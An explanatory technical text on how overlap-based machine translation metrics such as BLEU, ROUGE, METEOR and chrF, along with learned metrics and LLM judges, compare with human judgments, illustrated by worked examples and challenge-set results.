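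With so few matches, a little luck changes the score a lot. The Orejuela sentence from the previous section had three 4-gram matches and 15 unigram matches. One extra 4-gram match would raise its BLEU score by 7%, while one extra unigram match, by itself, would raise it by less than 2%. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Doddington, 2002) attributes this difference to BLEU's geometric mean.

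### Short n-grams for adequacy, long ones for fluency

The best length also depends on which human rating the score is meant to predict. In 2002, Papineni and colleagues varied BLEU's maximum n and compared the results with ARPA's 1994 ratings of French–English and Spanish–English translations. Unigrams alone seemed to predict adequacy best, while longer n-grams agreed better with fluency. On the Spanish–English texts, they could match sequences of up to 16 words, which they thought might be because Spanish is easier than French to translate into English.

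These results come from six French–English systems and five Spanish–English ones, counting one human translator in each group. A correlation over five or six points is weak evidence, particularly when the human translator is likely to score far above the rest. But Lin and Och (2004), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence*, found the same pattern with eight Chinese–English systems and 919 segments. The table gives the correlation between BLEU and the systems' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

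| Longest n-gram in BLEU | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The fall in the correlation with adequacy is well outside the margin of error, but the rise in the correlation with fluency is within it when capitalization is preserved. When Lin and Och lowercased the text, the fluency correlation rose from 0.73 with unigrams to 0.93 with 12-grams, a difference too large for the choice of test sentences to explain.

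Surprisingly, unigram overlap predicts ratings of meaning best, even though it ignores word order and so can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Papineni and colleagues explain that adequacy depends more on getting the words right. In *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation*, Turian, Shen and Melamed (2003) also found that unigrams ranked Chinese–English systems best. They add that no system at the time handled English syntax well, so getting a few words in the right order rarely affected the adequacy rating. Longer matches often came from stock phrases such as "of the" and "Xinhua News Agency".

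In the 2002 result, the systems that found more of the right words also conveyed more of the message, but this doesn't show that a bag of words captures meaning. Those systems presumably rarely produced a fluent sentence with all the right words and the roles reversed. If a system did this often, unigram precision would give every such sentence a perfect score, and the correlation with adequacy would fall. Choosing a maximum n therefore involves guessing which errors the systems make.

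Papineni and colleagues recommended longer n-grams for good systems and shorter ones for poor systems. Turian and colleagues suspected the same, and their own score has a setting for it. It divides the matched words into unbroken runs and computes the size of the match as

$$\text{size} = \Big(\sum_{r} \text{length}(r)^{e}\Big)^{1/e}$$

Dividing by the candidate's length gives precision, and dividing by the reference's length gives recall. With e = 1 the score only counts matching words, so A gets 8/8 and B gets 6/8. With e = 2 longer runs get modest extra weight. A's runs are "the man", "bit", "the dog" and "in the park", which give √18/8 = 0.53. B's are "dog bit" and "man in the park", which give √20/8 = 0.56, so B, which has the right meaning, now ranks above A.

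Later evidence doesn't simply support using longer n-grams as systems improve. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, compared scores for each n-gram length with people's quality scores for individual sentences of system output from WMT's 2015 and 2016 evaluations. The average correlation was 0.54 for unigrams, 0.53 for bigrams, 0.48 for trigrams and 0.41 for 4-grams. This is a good reason not to judge single sentences by 4-grams, but it isn't a fair test of 4-grams over a whole test set, because long matches are particularly scarce in single sentences.

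### Giving more weight to rare n-grams

BLEU gives a match on "of the" as much credit as a match on "earthquake struck". Doddington, who worked at NIST, changed this in what became known as the *NIST score*. It weights each n-gram by how hard its last word is to predict from the words before it:

$$\text{info}(w_1 \ldots w_n) = \log_2 \frac{\text{count}(w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})}{\text{count}(w_1 \ldots w_n)}$$

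The counts come from the reference translations, and for a unigram the numerator is the total number of tokens in those translations. If "the" makes up 600 of 10,000 tokens, a match on it has a weight of log₂(10,000/600), or about 4. A match on a word that occurs once has a weight of about 13. If "Agency" follows every occurrence of "Xinhua News", the full trigram has a weight of log₂ 1 = 0, so matching it adds nothing to the score beyond the weights of its shorter n-grams.

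The score then adds up the weights of the matches for n from 1 to 5:

$$\text{NIST} = \text{BP}' \cdot \sum_{n=1}^{5} \frac{\text{total info of matched } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the candidate}}$$

Because this is a sum rather than a product, a missing 5-gram match doesn't reduce the score to zero. The result can be well above 1, so it isn't comparable with a BLEU score. BP′ penalizes small differences in length less than BLEU's penalty does. Doddington set it to 0.5 for output two-thirds as long as the average reference, and its formula lowers the score by about 5% when output is 10% too short, compared with about 10% for BLEU.

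The weights improved results for unigrams but worsened them for n-grams longer than two. Most long n-grams occur only once in a set of references, as do the shorter sequences they begin with, so their weight is zero. Doddington tried estimating the counts from a large news collection instead, but this did not clearly improve results. In practice, the NIST score depends mostly on the choice of uncommon words.

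*CIDEr*, a score for image captions, also favours rare n-grams, but it defines rarity by image. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write about a picture. They first reduce words to their stems, so that "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish". Each n-gram k in a sentence then gets the weight

$$g_k = \frac{h_k}{\sum_l h_l} \cdot \log \frac{|I|}{|I_k|}$$

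Here h_k is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the sentence, |I| is the number of images in the test set, and |I_k| is the number of images with at least one reference caption that contains the n-gram. An n-gram found in the captions of every image gets the weight log 1 = 0. The weights of all n-grams of one length form a vector, g, and CIDEr compares the candidate c with each of the m references s_j by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

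$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when two captions have the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. It falls when the candidate adds or omits n-grams, so it reflects both precision and recall. The final score is the average of the cosines for n from 1 to 4.

Because CIDEr averages over the references, it favours typical wording, and it needs many references to establish what is typical. Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 captions per image. They also warn that the captions people like best are often not the ones most similar to what people write, so a high CIDEr score shows that a caption is conventional, not that it is good. Adding other images to the test set, or removing them, changes the weights, which changes a caption's score even when the caption stays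 the same.

Chen and colleagues' evaluation server uses CIDEr-D, a variant that is harder to game. It omits CIDEr's stemming, limits the credit for repeated words, and multiplies the score by 10 and by a length penalty. A caption six words longer or shorter than a reference keeps 61% of its score against that reference. Researchers still use CIDEr for new captioning tasks. For example, *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it for descriptions of traffic scenes.

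### Counting what the candidate leaves out

A summary can consist entirely of phrases from the reference and still omit the main point. BLEU's brevity penalty notices only that a text is short, not which parts are missing. *ROUGE*, which Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed for summaries, measures recall instead:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

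Papers usually report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, the versions for unigrams and bigrams. When there are several references, the score is based on the closest one. Recall alone favors longer summaries, because extra text can add matches but never removes any. This did little harm in the evaluations Lin had in mind, where summaries had target lengths of 10 to 400 words. When systems choose their own length, papers need to report precision or length alongside ROUGE recall.

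*ROUGE-L* removes the need to choose n. It finds the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with or without other words in between. If the reference has m tokens and the candidate has n, then

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

In ROUGE-L, β controls how much recall counts. Lin set it so high for the summary evaluations that only recall mattered, Chen and colleagues use 1.2, and Lin and Och's worked examples use 1. Scores computed with different values of β are not comparable.

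Lin and Och illustrate an advantage of ROUGE-L over BLEU with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each match three unigrams and one bigram, so BLEU limited to bigrams gives them the same score. The longest common subsequence has three words for the first candidate and two for the second, so ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. But ROUGE-L counts only one subsequence, so "the gunman police killed" also gets 0.5, because either "the gunman" or "police killed" counts, but not both.

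Lin and Och proposed *ROUGE-S* to credit both. It counts every pair of words that occur in the same order, even if other words come between them. "The gunman police killed" scores 0.33 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.17. Without a limit on the distance between the two words, ROUGE-S also credits accidental pairs such as "the … the". In the dog-and-man example, A matches 23 of the reference's 28 pairs and B matches only 15, partly because A has all three occurrences of "the".

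### Matching words that differ in form

"Kill" and "killed" are different strings, so none of the scores above counts them as a match unless a program reduces both to their stem first. METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) pairs individual words of the candidate and the reference in stages. It pairs identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms listed in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English word senses. Each word can have at most one partner. If several pairings match the same number of words, METEOR chooses the one with the fewest crossing lines when one sentence is written above the other and lines connect the partners.

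With P as the share of candidate words that have a partner, and R as the share of reference words, the score is

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10\,P\,R}{R + 9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}\right)$$

The fraction at the front averages precision and recall, with recall weighted nine times as heavily. Banerjee and Lavie thought BLEU's brevity penalty a poor substitute for recall, and in their tests recall alone agreed better with human ratings of systems than BLEU did. The rest of the formula lowers the score when matched words are scattered or out of order. A *chunk* is a group of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences, so a perfect copy is one chunk. If no two neighbouring words match in order, every match is its own chunk and the score is halved. METEOR measures word order directly, so it doesn't need long n-grams, but it does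 need a stemmer and a list of synonyms for each language.

*chrF* gets some of the same benefit without a dictionary by counting runs of characters instead of words. "Kill" and "killed" share the runs "kil", "ill" and "kill", so an incorrect ending loses only part of the credit. A program computes precision and recall for runs of one to six characters, averages each over the six lengths, and combines the averages:

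$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

Setting β to 2 gives recall twice the weight of precision. Popović found that 3 worked about equally well but preferred 2, partly because another team had reported that systems tuned with β set to 3 produced overlong sentences. The variant chrF++ adds word unigrams and bigrams to the average.

In Popović's tests, runs of three and four characters agreed with human scores better than any word n-gram did, with an average correlation of 0.58. The advantage was largest for translation into Russian, which marks grammatical roles through word endings. Four-character runs reached correlations of 0.68 and 0.66 in two separate years, while single words reached 0.60 and 0.56. Matching characters doesn't identify synonyms, though. chrF gives almost no credit for "automobile" when the reference has "car", whereas METEOR can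 match the two.

### The two candidates under each score

The table below gives these scores for A and B. METEOR uses its 2005 settings, ROUGE-L uses β = 1, and chrF ignores spaces. CIDEr needs a set of images, so its row assumes that "a" and "the" occur in the captions of every image and that all other n-grams are equally rare. The table omits NIST because its weights mean little when the only reference text is one sentence.

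| Score | A (roles reversed) | B (articles changed) | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0.41 | Translation, over a whole test set |
| ROUGE-1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Content of summaries of similar length |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.71 | 0.57 | The same, with some attention to phrasing |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.75 | Summaries, where other words may separate the matches |
| METEOR | 0.88 | 0.74 | Single sentences, in languages with a stemmer and synonym list |
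| chrF | 0.73 | 0.62 | Translation into languages with many word endings |
| CIDEr | 0.47 | 0.53 | Captions with many references per image |

Most of the scores designed to improve on BLEU do worse here. METEOR matches all eight of A's words in five chunks: "the", "man", "bit the", "dog" and "in the park". Its penalty for disorder is only 12%. B has just two chunks, but it loses a quarter of its score because "a" has no match. ROUGE-L ties A and B because the longest common subsequence has six words for both. The subsequence skips "dog" and "man" in A and two occurrences of "the" in B, and ROUGE-L counts all four omissions equally.

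One sentence isn't enough reason to reject METEOR or chrF, which handle inflected words much better than BLEU. But it shows that a score can include word order and still give it too little weight to detect a reversal. A user who cares about who did what to whom should first test the score on a few such pairs.

Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of score. Lin also tested ROUGE after removing *stopwords*, common words such as "the", "a" and "in". Without them, the reference and B both become "dog bit man park", while A becomes "man bit dog park". ROUGE-2 is then 1 for B and 0 for A, the reverse of the ranking in the table. But many stopword lists also contain "not", and removing the words on such a list reduces both "the dog is dangerous" and "the dog is not dangerous" to "dog dangerous".

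## How to find sentences where overlap and meaning part

A user can learn what affects an overlap score by changing one thing in a sentence and scoring it again. The edits below start from a warning that might appear in a medicine leaflet: "the patient should not take this drug with alcohol or on an empty stomach".

### One warning, edited seven ways

Deleting "not" turns the warning into dangerous advice. The edited sentence has 13 tokens, and all of them occur in the reference. The only bigram missing from the reference is "should take", and the two trigrams and three 4-grams that contain it are missing too. The precisions for 1-grams to 4-grams are therefore 13/13, 11/12, 9/11 and 7/10, and their geometric mean is 0.85. The sentence is one token shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 14/13), or 0.93, and the BLEU score is 0.79.

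A translator might write "patients must not drink alcohol with this medicine or take it without food", which is a faithful paraphrase. Six of its 13 tokens appear in the reference, but none of its bigrams do, so its BLEU is 0, or 0.04 with SacreBLEU's default smoothing. The table lists some smaller edits.

| Edit | Meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "not" deleted | Reversed | 0.79 |
| "not" becomes "always" | Reversed | 0.78 |
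| "not" becomes "never" | Kept | 0.78 |
| "alcohol" becomes "water" | Changed | 0.78 |
| "drug" becomes "medicine" | Kept | 0.78 |
| Sentence starts "on an empty stomach or with alcohol" | Kept | 0.67 |
| Whole sentence paraphrased | Kept | 0 |

All four substitutions get the same score. A token in the middle of a sentence belongs to one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, and replacing it with any word that isn't in the reference spoils all ten. If the reference has k tokens, the product of the four precisions is then

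$$\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{k-3}{k-1}\cdot\frac{k-5}{k-2}\cdot\frac{k-7}{k-3}$$

A wrong name or a wrong dose would lower BLEU exactly as much as a synonym in the same position. The drop is smaller in longer sentences. In a 30-token sentence, one wrong word in the middle leaves a BLEU of 0.91. A wrong word at either end of a sentence breaks only one n-gram of each length, so starting the warning with "a patient" leaves 0.92. A wrong name at the start of a sentence therefore lowers BLEU less than a harmless synonym in the middle.

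Metrics that count synonyms as matches can score some of the harmless edits more fairly, but they don't help with the missing "not". METEOR still gives that sentence 0.93 because it lacks only one of the reference's 14 words.

### Giving content words more weight

BLEU gives content words no more weight than function words such as "of". The NIST score addresses this by favouring rare n-grams. Babych, in *Weighted N-gram model for evaluating Machine Translation output*, instead tried a weight for each word in each text:

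$$S = \ln \frac{(P_{\text{text}} - P_{\text{rest}})\cdot N}{P_{\text{all}}}$$

P is the word's share of all tokens, calculated separately for the text, the rest of the collection, and the whole collection. N is the proportion of texts that don't contain the word. Words concentrated in one text, such as names, get a high S. A matching n-gram that contains a word with an S above 1 adds S to the count instead of 1.

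Babych tested this on four French–English systems from ARPA's 1994 evaluation. Human raters had ranked one of them, the statistical system Candide, second for fluency but last for adequacy. BLEU ranked it second. Recall with the new weights ranked it third, closer to its adequacy rank.

The weights can make other errors count less, though. In an article about oil prices, "OPEC" and "quota" got a weight of 2.9 and "price" got 1.6, but "million" got only 0.8. The program therefore gave "million" no extra weight, so writing "billion" instead would lower a system's score no more than a wrong preposition would. "Not" presumably also gets no extra weight, since it occurs in most texts. Raising the weight of "drug" and "alcohol" would then make the missing "not" a smaller part of the total.

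### How many scrambled versions score the same

BLEU checks word order only within matching n-grams, so whole phrases can change places without lowering the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of rearrangements that score at least as well as the original candidate.

A candidate with k tokens has k − 1 bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens. Suppose b of them match a reference. Cutting the sentence between the two tokens of each unmatched bigram leaves k − b blocks. Every matching n-gram of two or more tokens lies inside one block, because all the bigrams within it also match. Reordering the blocks therefore keeps every match, and new neighbours can only add matches. The length stays the same, so the brevity penalty does too. The blocks have (k − b)! possible orders, so at least that many versions score as well as the original or better.

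The Orejuela sentence, with its BLEU of 0.42, has 18 tokens and 10 matching bigrams, which gives eight blocks. Three are single tokens ("when", "taken" and the first comma), and the other five are "to Miami, Florida.", "to the American plane", "which will", "he was" and "appeared calm". The eight blocks can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders. One order, which also scores 0.42, is "he was which will taken to the American plane, when appeared calm to Miami, Florida." Callison-Burch and colleagues found that some sentences from one leading system in the same evaluation had more than 10⁷³ orders, which requires at least 55 blocks.

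BLEU also allows a candidate to mix phrases from different references, so a string that begins "was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him" can score 0.42 too. The two words in the original that match no reference, "when" and "taken", could be replaced with any other unmatched words without changing the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest "black" and "helicopters".

They concede that the number of rearrangements falls as the candidate approaches a reference. The drug warning without "not" is dangerous, but it has 13 tokens and 11 matching bigrams, so the bound is only 2! = 2. The faithful paraphrase has no matching bigrams, so the bound is 13!, or about 6.2 billion. The bound depends on how closely a candidate follows the reference's wording, so it can be very large for a good free translation. It can also be large for the output of today's systems. If 26.6% of bigrams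 match, as in the example from SacreBLEU's documentation, a 25-token sentence has about six matching bigrams and at least 19! orders, roughly 10¹⁷.

But fluent systems hardly ever produce these scrambled versions. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) analysed how automatic correction programs, mostly built on large language models, edited translations that also came mostly from such models. Word replacements typically made up more than half of the edits, and word moves were always the rarest kind. This evidence is indirect, because the edits show what the programs changed, not necessarily what was wrong. Still, it matches everyday experience with current systems, and it greatly weakens the permutation argument for comparing fluent translations.

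The argument about unmatched words still holds. A fluent system won't write "black helicopters", but it may write "water" where the reference has "alcohol", and BLEU scores that the same as writing "medicine" for "drug". Someone testing a metric for modern systems will learn more from plausible wrong words than from scrambled sentences.

### Two real translations of one sentence

BLEU can also misrank pairs of translations produced by real systems. One sentence in NIST's 2005 Arabic–English evaluation reported that Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference because King Abdullah II of Jordan had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare two translations of it. Two judges rated each translation for adequacy and fluency on five-point scales.

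| | Garbled translation | Clear translation |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the wording | "Kharazi's statements to the conference because of the Jordanian King" | "Kharrazi will not attend the conference" |
| Matching unigrams | 27 | 24 |
| Matching bigrams | 20 | 19 |
| Matching trigrams | 15 | 15 |
| Matching 4-grams | 10 | 12 |
| Adequacy | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
| Fluency | 3 and 2 | 5 and 4 |

The clear translation is slightly longer, so its matches are a smaller share of its n-grams. Before any brevity penalty, its BLEU is about 0.57, compared with about 0.6 for the garbled one. The garbled translation omits the boycott. The clear one conveys it with "will not attend" instead of the reference's "would boycott", and spells the minister's name differently.

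Callison-Burch and colleagues chose this pair to make their point, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen. The clear translation was also partly human work, since English speakers had selected among alternative phrases and edited the result. That may be why its wording was further from the references than the other entry's.

### Building a fair set of pairs

A *challenge set* collects many such pairs, each with a better and a worse text that differ in a known way. Its results depend heavily on how its makers wrote the better text. If the better text is a copy of the reference, an overlap score will almost always rank it higher, since nearly any edit reduces the overlap. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits that changed the legal effect of sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may". Even a plain count of shared words scored the unedited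 copy above the edited one in 99.2% of cases.

For this reason Baral also measures how much of a score's range an edit uses up. If m(s, t) is the score for comparing the original sentence s with another text t, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s, s) - m(s, \text{edited})}{m(s, s) - m(s, \text{unrelated})}$$

The margin is 1 if a scorer rates the edited sentence as low as an unrelated one, and 0 if the edit doesn't change the score. The shared-word count had an average margin of only 0.079.

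A larger margin doesn't prove that a score detects meaning, however. Removing "not" from the drug warning lowers BLEU from 1 to 0.79, a margin of 0.21 if an unrelated sentence scores 0. But replacing "drug" with "medicine", which is harmless, gives a margin of 0.22. A useful test therefore pairs each harmful edit with a harmless one of the same size. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies this principle to LLM judges. It includes edits that should change the verdict, and paraphrases and layout changes that should not. Baral lists the lack of such paraphrases in his set as a limitation.

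Programs can make some of the edits, such as the simple ones in *BabelJudge* (2026), which reorder sentences, alter numbers, remove names, cut off the end of a text or pad it with repetitions. Other errors need a person to check them. For *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, specialists first examined actual errors by language models, then vetted edits that a program had made to imitate them. The final set has 1,031 pairs with an error and 334 with an acceptable variation. The unedited translations are by GPT-4o-mini and the references are by the 19th-century translator James Legge, so the unedited translations have no built-in advantage in overlap.

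### What overlap scores and learned metrics miss

In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) assembled pairs of correct and incorrect translations covering 68 kinds of error, and advised developers to rely less on surface overlap with the reference. The table uses results from *ACES* (2023) to compare overlap scores with two learned metrics, COMET-22, which uses both the original and a reference, and CometKiwi, which uses only the original. It shows the percentage of pairs in which each metric scored the correct translation higher, converted from the published figures.

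| Error | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 39 | 58 | 70 | 81 |
| Word too vague | 7 | 20 | 63 | 80 |
| Word too specific | 8 | 15 | 75 | 88 |
| Error that takes world knowledge to spot | 12 | 35 | 69 | 79 |
| Omission | 71 | 89 | 91 | 96 |
| Addition | 87 | 82 | 65 | 77 |
| Text left untranslated | 68 | 89 | 86 | 45 |
| Wrong language | 83 | 85 | 54 | 35 |

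Random choice would give 50%. BLEU can fall to 7% only if the wrong translation usually matches the reference at least as well as the correct one does, which happens when the correct one is a paraphrase and the wrong one changes a single word. The learned metrics do much better on these errors, but worse than BLEU when a system adds material or answers in the wrong language. They use multilingual networks that represent sentences with the same meaning similarly in every language, so they can fail to penalize an answer in the wrong language. An overlap score penalizes it because the strings don't match.

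More recent pairs confirm that learned metrics have improved on negation and on who did what to whom, but are weaker on numbers and dates. Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, had two translation experts write 1,850 faulty Greek versions of English sentences, with one error each. COMETKiwi scored the correct version higher in 99% of pairs for negation, reversed roles and names, 89% for numbers, and 72% for dates and times. The average gap between the correct and faulty versions' scores was 0.156 for reversed roles and 0.105 for negation, but only 0.015 for numbers and 0.003 for dates. With gaps that small, a difference in style between two systems' translations could easily outweigh a wrong date.

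Kalogeros and colleagues also tested five general-purpose embedding models, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers and compare the lists. These did better on dates, scoring 93% to 100%, but scored only 40% to 61% on pronouns. Such models can also rank a pair correctly by only a very small margin. In Baral's legal test, the embedding models and a related method, BERTScore, always scored the unedited sentence higher, but by only 0.022 to 0.039, an even smaller margin than that of the shared-word count.

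Two challenge sets from WMT's 2025 evaluation reveal other weaknesses. CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Lavie and colleagues report that reference-free learned metrics, including COMETKiwi and MetricX, often rate these highly. N-gram precision would be less likely to do so, because nearly every irrelevant word lowers it. GAMBIT+ pairs equally correct translations that differ only in grammatical gender. The source text doesn't specify whether a person, such as a nurse, is a man or a woman. All the scorers analysed gave the two versions significantly different scores on average, mostly in favour of the masculine one, although the gap varied widely.

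### What LLM judges miss

A language model that judges sentences by meaning can still give too little weight to an error. Baral asked one to rate how well each edited clause preserved the original's legal meaning, out of ten. It gave the altered clauses 6.7 on average, a margin of 0.37. This was partly because the instructions were to deduct one point per error, and a complete reversal is a single error. With a bare instruction without the list of error types, the margin rose to 0.69. Scores also differed between similar changes. Clauses in which "must" had become "may" got 4.7, while the opposite change got 8.0.

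The most sensitive scorer in that test was an *entailment model*, a network that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. It had a margin of 0.67 when applied in both directions. Baral warns that such models train on many examples of negation and of words like "all" and "some", so this one may have responded to the form of the edits rather than their legal effect. Swapping "insurer" and "insured" was among the hardest edits to detect, with an average margin of 0.035 across all 13 scorers.

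*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found a similar lack of sensitivity with scientific claims. Its edits made claims overstate the evidence, for example by widening the population or removing a hedge. Judges were much better at ignoring irrelevant changes than at noticing these edits. A test that checks only whether a judge is stable, for example when the answers are reordered, would miss this problem.

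In the Classical Chinese study, every scorer scored the original translation higher than one with its words shuffled, but none reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke". GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model for a rating, responded strongly to wrong words but not to missing subjects and objects. MetricX-24, a learned metric, detected both, while BLEU and chrF reacted weakly to both. These results are relative because the study standardized each scorer's drops in score, which normally means subtracting the average drop. chrF's score falls so far when the output is in Chinese instead of English that its other drops look small by comparison.

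Some faults only show up when sentences are read together. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) assembled Korean documents from sentences and paragraphs translated by different systems, so that names and tone could change from one to the next. Readers who compared such a passage with a consistent one identified the consistent one 87% of the time. But all 14 automatic scorers, including chrF, a document-level BLEU and LLM judges, gave both kinds of document practically equal scores. So did professional translators who rated the documents segment by segment, which suggests that the usual rating procedure gives raters no place to record inconsistency.

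How much each of these gaps matters depends on how often systems make the error. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that language models mostly preserve negation, though slightly less reliably than affirmative statements. The study measured this with an LLM judge rather than an overall quality score. The judge labeled the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negated, and the study compared that label with the original. This check would catch the missing "not" in the drug warning, which has an excellent BLEU score of 0.79.

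## How to test whether a higher score means better text

A challenge set shows which errors a score misses, but not how often those errors change the outcome of a real comparison. To find that out, researchers score ordinary output from several systems, have people rate the same output, and measure how well the scores and ratings agree. Published correlations for BLEU range from 0.99 to below zero, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their tests.

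### Testing on systems and on sentences

WMT's yearly evaluation is the usual model. Lavie and colleagues describe the 2025 evaluation, in which around 20 systems translated the same texts in each of 16 language pairs. For 14 pairs, raters marked each error as minor or major and then scored the whole passage from 0 to 100, with 33 meaning "flawed" and 66 "good". For the other two pairs, they also named each error's type, and a formula deducted 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Some translations went to every rater so that the organizers could check each rater's reliability.

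A system-level test compares each system's average rating with its overall score. A segment-level test compares ratings and scores for single sentences or passages. The same metric usually matches ratings much better at system level because random errors cancel out over many sentences. Suppose one system is 2 points better than another on every sentence, and a metric's estimate of that difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single sentence, the better system gets the higher score only 54% of the time. Averaged over 1,000 sentences, the error's standard deviation falls to about 0.6 points, and the better system gets the higher score more than 99% of the time.

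Systematic errors don't shrink. If a metric undervalues free translations, it will undervalue a system that translates freely, however large the test set is.

### How one system can create or destroy a correlation

Most studies report Pearson's correlation. For systems with scores x and average ratings y, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

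The farther a system is from the averages, the more it affects the correlation, so one system far from the rest can determine the result. Here are two invented tests with five systems each.

| System | BLEU, test 1 | Rating, test 1 | BLEU, test 2 | Rating, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 30 | 66 |
| B | 31 | 72 | 31 | 68 |
| C | 32 | 72 | 32 | 70 |
| D | 33 | 70 | 33 | 72 |
| E | 10 | 30 | 29 | 74 |

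In test 1, BLEU and the ratings are uncorrelated for systems A to D (r = 0). Adding the very poor system E raises r to 0.99, although BLEU still doesn't help in choosing among the other four. In test 2, BLEU correlates perfectly with the ratings for A to D (r = 1). Adding E, which might be a good system that words things differently from the reference, lowers r to 0. Counting pairs of systems gives a steadier result, since BLEU puts six of the ten pairs in the same order as the raters in both tests.

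IBM's first evidence for BLEU came from an experiment much like test 1. Papineni and colleagues took 50 Chinese sentences, each translated into English by three machines and two people, and had 20 judges rate the 250 translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the ten judges who spoke only English and 0.96 for the ten native speakers of Chinese. A later test on Arabic, also with three machines and two human translators, gave 0.98. The human translators probably scored far above the machines, as in IBM's French and Spanish tests, so the five points nearly formed two clusters. The results are therefore good evidence that BLEU could tell professional translators from the machines of the time, but weak evidence that it could rank the machines.

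The 2005 NIST evaluation of Arabic–English translation resembled test 2. Callison-Burch and colleagues report that the entry people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. This was the human-assisted entry that produced the clear translation of the Kharazi sentence. The table gives R², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings explained by a straight-line relationship with BLEU.

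| Rating | R² with all seven entries | R² without the human-assisted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

Neither column is correct for every comparison. The six remaining entries were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. Someone choosing among such systems could reasonably rely on the second column, but not someone judging a system that works differently.

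Fully automatic systems can cause the same problem. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, which translated using hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. They trained one statistical system on all their data and the other on a sixty-fourth of it, an amount chosen to put its BLEU score slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking broad changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design, but not for comparing radically different ones.

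In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that outliers in WMT data often made researchers falsely confident in a metric. A reader who sees a high correlation should therefore ask for the scatter plot, or at least the correlation without the best and worst systems.

### What the translation studies found

BLEU works best when the compared systems translate the same sentences, which removes differences in how hard the text is. Coughlin (2003), in *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality*, collected 124 evaluations at Microsoft, mostly of 250 sentences each. Four to seven people rated each translation from 1 to 4, and BLEU used only one reference per sentence. Across all 124 evaluations, which did not all use the same sentences, the correlation between BLEU and the human ratings was 0.81. The evaluations came in pairs in which two systems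 translated the same text, and the system that people preferred had the higher BLEU score in 59 of the 62 pairs. In two of the three exceptions, the average ratings differed by less than 0.01.

Nearly all of that text came from computer manuals and support documents, where editors insist on consistent wording. Coughlin suspected this was why a single reference was enough. For parliamentary debates, which allow more ways of saying the same thing, the correlation was −0.13, based on only eight evaluations.

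Coughlin also reports a correlation of 0.993 for sets of more than 500 sentences, but this figure means less than it seems to because she built the sets to vary widely in quality. She pooled the rated sentences and sorted them by the share of words that matched the reference, which put the worst matches in one set and the best in another. The resulting range was much wider than a developer would ever see between two versions of a system.

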